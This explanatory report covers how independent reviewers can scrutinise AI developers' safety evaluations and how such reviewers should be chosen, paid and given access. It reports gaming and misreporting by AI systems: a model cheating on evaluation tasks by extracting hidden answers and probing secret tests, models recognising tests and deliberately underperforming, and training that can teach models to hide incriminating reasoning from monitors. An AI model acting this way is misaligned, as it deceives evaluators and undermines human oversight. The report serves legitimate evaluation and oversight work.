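The reviewer also needs to know which safeguards were on during testing. If a model refuses half the questions, its score reflects its refusals as well as its abilities, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off. In June 2026, METR (2026) had access to both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. Testing both kinds is useful because training a model to stop refusing can also make it less capable. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests on which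 OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows developers' safety testing, gives an example of a poorly supported claim that a model can't do something. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but he thought that on at least one of the tests, the testers had gotten substantially less out of the model than it was capable of. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its reasoning, because Anthropic hadn't tried to train the model to do so. OpenAI used further training to look for the worst case with its gpt-oss models, and had outsiders review the method.

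How much effort the testers need to make depends on who the claim is about. A lone amateur probably won't retrain a model, but a well-funded group might, and anyone with the right equipment can once the developer has published the model's weights. The reviewer can ask for the scores at successive stages of the testers' work. If the last week spent on prompts raised the score by ten points, another week might have raised it further.

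### How many trials were there?

A model's true failure rate may be well above zero even if a developer puts it in 100 situations where it could do something harmful and it never does. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. For a true rate of 1%, that chance is 37%.

The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which 100 trials would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), which is 2.95%, or about 3%. For any large number of trials *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

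A failure rate of 3% would mean about 30,000 failures in a million uses, but the test results are also consistent with zero. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one per million uses, the developer would need about three million clean trials. Counting clean trials is therefore not enough to support a claim that a catastrophic failure is extremely rare, and the reviewer should look for other evidence.

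The trials also have to be independent. If the developer wrote ten situations and ran each of them ten times, the model may respond to a given situation much the same way every time. In the worst case, the 100 runs count as only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. The limit applies only to uses that resemble the test, so we can learn little about hostile requests or other languages from 100 polite requests in English.

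Comparing two groups of people causes even more problems, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

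Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. A developer could truthfully report that AI made no significant difference, or even that the AI group did slightly worse, without disclosing this uncertainty.

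The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The estimate is some evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025,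 but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

The participants may not have got the most out of the models either. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users, or users of newer models, could get a different result.

When a developer cites a null result, the reviewer should ask how much help from the model would have been worrying and compare that with the top of the uncertainty interval. If doubling a beginner's chances of success would be unacceptable, the result is reassuring only if the whole interval for the ratio of success rates with and without the model is below 2.

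### Are the tasks sound, and new to the model?

A model can fail a task because the task is impossible, or pass it because the marking is careless. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* showed how common these problems can be in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark that gives models programming tasks from real projects and checks their work with hidden automatic tests. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

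OpenAI first used an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely.

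OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- The hidden tests demand details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject correct work.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that the model couldn't reasonably guess.
- The instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.
- The hidden tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.

The first three usually make a model look weaker than it is, and the last makes it look stronger. They don't necessarily cancel out. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken ones, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The model might have passed every sound task, or it might have passed all 249 broken ones and only 338 of the sound ones, so its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

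When a risk report claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the worst faults in its evaluations are those that mark correct work as wrong, because they make the model look weaker than it is. A reviewer can check whether such faults are common without a full audit, by spending an afternoon reading 20 randomly chosen tasks with an expert. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the chance that all 20 are sound is less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰). A sample this small will probably reveal a problem of that size, but not measure it accurately.

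Models may also have seen the answers in training. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro because training data had increasingly contaminated an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had also examined the 27.6% of the older benchmark's tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the instructions could hardly score above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Some of that score may have come from memory, because a model that remembers the published solution can pass even an unfair task. After the July audit, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

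Memorised answers are a serious problem when a test measures good behaviour. A model that was trained on the test's trick questions may refuse those and still comply with a similar request in different words. Memorisation is less of a problem when the claim is that a model lacks an ability, because it makes the model look more capable.

### Would another scoring rule change the result?

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the clearest example of how much scoring can matter. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests were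 checking.

METR had to decide how to count these runs, and it published the results of three choices:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the runs with cheating also removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. The interval for the estimate without those runs therefore ranges from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

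Which of these rules is right depends on the claim being tested. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the claim is about how much the model can do without cheating, but it may underestimate this, because a model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out. If the claim is that a model can't get around its restrictions, successful cheating is evidence against the claim, and recording it only as a failure discards that evidence.

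METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is reasonable, but a trend is least useful for identifying a model that departs from it. A report that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would have hidden how uncertain the test result was.

Smaller choices in a test's design, such as its answer format, can also hide a change in capability. OpenAI tested its o3 model on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work, and had it choose one correct answer from a list. Reed and colleagues report that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in this format, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models identify all the correct answers to each question,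 and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the difference between the models.

If an AI model grades the answers, the reviewer should ask whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from models in their own family and scored them more favourably.

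### Could the model recognise the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. It causes a problem when a developer uses test behaviour to predict behaviour in real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Similarly, most drivers check their mirrors more carefully during a driving test than they do a year later, so a perfect test doesn't show how they usually drive.

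A model's ability to recognise tests can make a large sample almost useless. Suppose a model behaves well in 100 trials but recognises 95 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other five trials show how it behaves when it doesn't, and five clean trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence). Running more trials of the same kind helps very little, because the model will recognise most of those too.

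Awareness of being tested can also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately does badly. A writer for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, argues that tests of whether models can act without being noticed seem weak because models probably recognise the tests and might underperform on purpose. The writer adds that testers may not have brought out the models' full ability.

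Nobody has a complete solution. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are very hard to generalize beyond the specific settings of the test. But he also saw fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal, so he evidently thinks some findings are still valid despite the problem.

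Reviewers can ask for the results to be split by whether the model mentioned being tested in its chain of thought. If it misbehaved in none of the 80 runs where it mentioned a test and in two of the 20 where it didn't, the overall rate is 2%, but 10% is a better guide to real use. This check is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing the test results with records of real use, including use inside the company, also helps.

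METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation it was in. The model's faults were fairly easy to see, which METR took as a good sign because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection instead of improving. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which of these happened through ordinary testing before release.

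### When did the developer set the threshold?

Reviewers should check that the developer set the threshold, the score at which a model would count as dangerous, before running the test. A developer that sees a score of 62% and only then sets the threshold at 70% can choose whatever number makes the result look safe. The reviewer should ask for a dated record of the threshold, preferably one that the developer gave to somebody outside the company before the test began.

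She should also ask what she could conclude from a score on each side of the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on which science students score 60%. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A model that scores above 60% may or may not have that skill and needs more testing. On a very hard test, a high score is strong evidence of skill, but a low score rules out very little.

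*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) complains that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help beginners create known biological threats. o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI said scores on the fourth were close to the maximum. Stein-Perlman couldn't find any statement of which results would have led OpenAI to conclude that the model could already provide such help. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its view, but the published scores don't show them.

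Changing a threshold late can be acceptable. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure after their trial had ended. Nobody analysing the data yet knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favour one group. A developer testing its own model knows whose model it is, so it doesn't have this safeguard and has to set the threshold early.

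### Could an outsider check all this?

A reviewer with access to the company can ask for missing details, but everyone else has only the published report. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a list of what such a report should include when it covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in 2025 with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

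1. The threat that the test is relevant to, with an example question.
2. How the testers built and marked the test.
3. Which version of the model they tested, with what safeguards and elicitation.
4. The scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
5. How people do on the same test, or why such a comparison isn't suitable.
6. What the developer concludes, and which results would have changed its mind.

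A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. On uncertainty, for example, a labelled confidence interval earns half a point. For the full point, the developer must also give the number of runs and present the figures clearly. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to another paper doesn't count.

A developer can leave out details that would be dangerous to publish and still earn the point. It has to show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about them.

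STREAM scores only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for describing a bad test in complete detail, though readers could then see how bad it was. The standard also doesn't fully cover trials with human participants, such as the one by Hong and colleagues.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For eight of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report fully satisfied the criterion, and for another eight, at least one partly satisfied it. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

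Individual tests scored worse than this summary suggests. For its best-reported test, Google DeepMind at least partly met five of the 19 applicable criteria, while Anthropic met 11 of 23 and OpenAI 11 of 20. Google DeepMind also compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of these.

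All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed, so low marks are not surprising. The researchers did send their judgements to the companies for comment. They picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse.

Larger studies have found gaps well beyond biology. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, on tests of all kinds. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a model setting. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These few cases may not be typical, but the differences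 are a good reason not to trust a score that only the developer has reported.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automatically scored the documentation of 50 models for less than three dollars in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, but most providers scored less than 60%. The documentation lost the most points for missing information on deception, followed by hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

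A high score for documentation doesn't guarantee good safety work. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI a failing grade for safety overall. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and work with outside testers. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because they are several months apart and cover different things.

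Outside testers leave gaps in their reports too. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model.

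## Choosing and paying independent reviewers

A reviewer who knows how to check a test may still soften her report if the company under review can reward or punish her. Suppose the county engineer picks the second engineer, pays her, and decides whether to hire her to review the next bridge. Even if she is honest, she may describe the light-lorry test as "a useful start" instead of stating its flaws plainly.

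### How a reviewer comes to depend on the company

The fee is the most obvious tie between the reviewer and the company. If the company pays only for a favourable report, the report can't be trusted. The contract should therefore fix the fee in advance and make it payable whatever the reviewer finds, which adds almost nothing to the cost of the review. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

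However, a reviewer on a fixed fee can still hope for repeat work. Suppose a developer pays a small firm $500,000 for an annual review and will probably renew the contract four times. The firm gets its first $500,000 however critical it is, but a harsh review could cost it the next $2 million. The developer can rotate its reviewers so that none expects to return, or it can let somebody else choose them. Rotation is expensive because each new reviewer spends weeks learning how the company works and then leaves just as she is getting good at the job.

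The reviewer may also hope to sell the company other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Banning reviewers from doing other business with the client would prevent this conflict of interest, but it would probably exclude most of the big consulting firms.

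Some reviewers own shares in the company they review, often because they used to work there and can't sell the shares yet. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This rule may leave a small team without the only member who has helped train a large model.

A reviewer may also want a job at the company later. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit roles, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on them. But if the period is long, a young researcher may skip reviewing and go straight to the developer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Friendships are even harder to regulate. METR has disclosed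 that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI company staff.

Even a reviewer who takes no money needs access, which the company can withdraw. METR acknowledged in the same disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. A contract can guarantee access for a fixed period and let the company end it early only for a security breach. But a company that can't remove a reviewer may give her less access from the start.

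Reviewers who can't avoid a tie to a developer can at least disclose it. Epoch AI, a research institute, developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, and TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) describes the complaints about the delay. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score on the benchmark was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before finishing its own evaluation. Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists its paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Readers of such a list know to be careful, but they still have to guess how much the money affected the work.

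### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to choose and pay reviewers comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common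 kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices the plants paid, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
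2. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

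The other plants kept the existing system. Towards the end of the study, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did when they repeated the readings. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

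The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the control group, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the new system closed about 70% of that gap. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining it.

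Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Extremely high readings at a few control plants made the estimated reduction larger. Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine, but when they capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

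The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. The regulator usually threatened to close plants or cut off their power if they were at more than ten times the limit, but it was much more lenient with those slightly over. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

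The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

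### What could carry over to AI

A central pool could work almost the same way for AI if developers agreed to pay into it or a law made them. Random assignment is harder. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use, and all of them were certified to do the same standard job. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, and far fewer could review any particular danger.

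Even if only three organisations can judge a report on biological weapons, a fund can choose one of them at random. A pool that small is enough, as long as the company doesn't choose the reviewer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, as it certainly does with an AI developer.

AI tests should be easier to repeat than measurements of factory emissions, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while emissions change from week to week. A second team could therefore rerun a random fifth of the tests under nearly identical conditions. If a reviewer had accepted ten scores without checking them, the second team would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if the conclusion depends on a single test, the chance of repeating that one is only 20%, so the second team should always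 rerun the tests that matter most to the conclusion.

Judgements are hard to check because nobody can measure whether a risk really was "very low". A second reviewer can reassess the argument, but may be the one who is wrong. Paying reviewers for accuracy is therefore a bad idea for most of the work. A reviewer who earns more by matching a colleague's ratings will try to guess those ratings.

The experiment also had a regulator's backing. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which helped pay for the study, notes that the regulator was strongly involved from the start. Nobody has equivalent power over AI companies, so a developer that disliked its assigned reviewer could refuse to give her access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations.

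There is no sign that AI reviewers invent data as the Gujarat auditors did, so the same reforms might achieve less. Reviewers are more likely to give the company the benefit of the doubt, which is much harder to detect than invented data.

### Four ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Example | Main pressure on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selects and pays | Apollo Research | Hope of the next contract |
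| Developer selects, donors pay | METR | Loss of access, and the donors' views |
| A pooled fund selects and pays | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | Whoever controls the fund |
| A government institute reviews | UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' priorities |

The first arrangement is the easiest to expand, because a developer that wants more reviews can buy them. It also attracts commercial firms. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would be embedded evaluators. These are outside reviewers who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. NPR called it the field's first partnership of this kind and reported that Accenture also had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. The two firms didn't mention the potential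 conflict of interest in their press releases about the evaluations.

If Accenture's evaluators found something alarming, they could hurt sales of a product that their colleagues are helping to sell. This conflict of interest is a bigger problem than the fee, though it doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient. A large consulting firm may be well suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is less clear that such a firm can judge whether a model is hiding its goals.

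METR is the main example of the second arrangement. It takes no payment from AI companies, including OpenAI, where it became one of four embedded assessors in November 2026. According to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

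In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A year earlier, Koivula and Tlaie had called philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. Philanthropy is evidently sufficient for METR for now, but one well-funded organisation can't review every developer, and donors can lose interest.

METR has ties to AI companies too. They give it a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors may also have opinions or investments. A donor who is very worried about AI could make it awkward for a reviewer to write that a danger is small. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, forbids its staff to trade shares on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information, but such a rule doesn't necessarily stop them from keeping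 shares they already own.

In the third arrangement, a fund both chooses and pays the reviewers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as a reviewer. Reviewers would rotate and have a protected way to report interference.

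This arrangement is the closest to the Gujarat system, and it deals with fees and repeat work better than the first two. Its weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A company might threaten to stop paying in order to influence the fund, and therefore every reviewer at once. A levy set by law for several years would prevent that.

A government institute can pay reviewers a steady salary, and its staff don't need to please a client. But ministers control its budget, and they may want their country's AI industry to grow. The British government has considered abolishing the Regulatory Policy Committee, which shows how a scrutiny body can annoy the government that pays for it. Like other reviewers, the institute also depends on developers' permission unless the law gives it a right of entry.

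The pooled fund looks like the best option in theory, but nobody has set one up for this purpose. Until someone does, a developer could get much of the benefit by paying the fee to a neutral body before the work begins and letting that body choose from a list of qualified reviewers.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026, a few days after several AI company leaders had endorsed embedded evaluators, an industry group published an open letter on how the arrangement should work. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

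1. **Independence.** AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company should embed more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and encourage them to publish where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
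3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact reports only for a limited time and for a few specified reasons.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator who reaches an unflattering conclusion should be safe from vindictive lawsuits and confident of continued funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

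Accenture seems to fail the first condition, unless its other work with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. Apollo's fees would pass, because the letter lets a developer pay as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This rule is weak because, in a market like Gujarat's, a fee can be fixed on paper and still depend on the findings when everyone knows who will choose the next auditor. The fourth condition goes further and requires secure funding, but the letter doesn't describe how to provide it.

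Many of the signatories lead organisations that would gain from these conditions. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, also works for Transluce, one of the four organisations that OpenAI selected two months later. These interests are a reason to read the letter carefully, but not to dismiss it, because people who do this work are also likely to know how companies interfere with it.

OpenAI published its own terms a few days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas and seven principles for assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication. When its programme began in November, OpenAI said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). There was no binding standard,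 but the Forum's conditions had been public for two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had picked credible partners but had fallen short of its chief executive's promise of employee-level access.

### Competence, and the case for several reviewers

Someone choosing a reviewer has to check for competence, which independence doesn't guarantee. They also have to check for honesty, because competent people can be dishonest. Each audit team in Gujarat had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the teams still filed false readings.

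A review of a full risk report needs at least one person who has trained or tested large models, a statistician, and a specialist in each danger, such as a virologist or a security engineer. It also needs someone who understands how companies make decisions and someone good at finding flaws in arguments. Few organisations have all these people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations subcontract or form consortia, and they propose an accreditation scheme with different levels and specialities. A simpler way to check candidates is to give them an old risk report with several planted errors and see how many they find.

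Using several organisations can widen the range of skills. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how OpenAI divided the work:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would catch them.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, to help with debugging and alignment.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
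- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it seems closer to a consultant than a reviewer. The other three mostly cover different subjects, which gives OpenAI more expertise but doesn't give readers a second opinion on each question.

A second review is worth paying for when a claim is among those that matter most. If one reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw, there is an 84% chance that at least one of two such reviewers, working independently, will spot it (1 − 0.4²). The gain is smaller if the reviewers have similar training or read the same company summary. The second review also takes up scarce experts' time, which they might otherwise spend examining a developer that has had no review.

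Two reviewers should write down their ratings before they see each other's. They can then meet, correct any factual mistakes, and publish both sets of ratings in one document, including any that changed after the meeting. For each remaining disagreement, they should explain whether they saw different evidence, drew different conclusions from the same evidence, or wanted different amounts of proof. If one rates a claim as well supported and the other thinks it has a critical flaw, a joint verdict of "some concerns" would describe neither opinion. Publishing the reviews separately would be almost as bad, because the company could quote only the more favorable one.

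### Insiders know more

A developer's staff will usually understand its systems better than any outsider, and good reviewers rely on them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

But people who know about a problem don't always report it. Before the Gujarat experiment began, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Yet the auditors had little reason to report what they knew, and they went on filing reports that put most plants just under the limit.

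Reviewers should therefore take evidence from insiders but decide the ratings themselves. A former employee can be a valuable member of the team if the review discloses the connection, but she shouldn't rate claims about her own work at the company or still own its shares.

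## Access, timing and publication

The terms of a review affect what insiders can tell the reviewer. They cover which systems, records and people she can reach, when in a model's life she can start, and how much of her report the public can read. Bad terms can limit even a good reviewer, just as an engineer's skill won't help much in giving a second opinion on a county bridge if she may only photograph it from the road or has to let the county edit her report.

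### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

Most outside testers of AI models work through an API, a connection over which their programs send requests to a model and get its answers back. A reviewer with an API can check how the model responds to the requests she thinks of. She can't check what the same model does inside the company, where it may have more powerful tools and fewer restrictions. Claims about that need other kinds of access:

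| What the reviewer can reach | A claim she can check | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The released model refuses certain requests | That the developer's own tests used the same model and settings |
| Unrestricted versions, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | The model can't do something even without safeguards | What in the training produced its behaviour |
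| Training records | Training didn't reward the model for hiding its reasoning | That the records are complete |
| Monitoring systems and sandboxes (closed environments for running AI agents) | The company would notice and contain an agent that misbehaved | That staff act on the warnings |
| Staff, meetings and internal messages | The company follows its written procedures | That people speak freely |

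These kinds of access don't follow a strict order. For example, METR interviewed an Anthropic employee for the 2025 pilot without placing anyone inside the company.

Some facts about training leave no clear trace in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by GovAI researchers, describes an error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Rewarding a model this way can teach it to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. A reviewer could find the affected episodes in the training records but couldn't count them by talking to the model.

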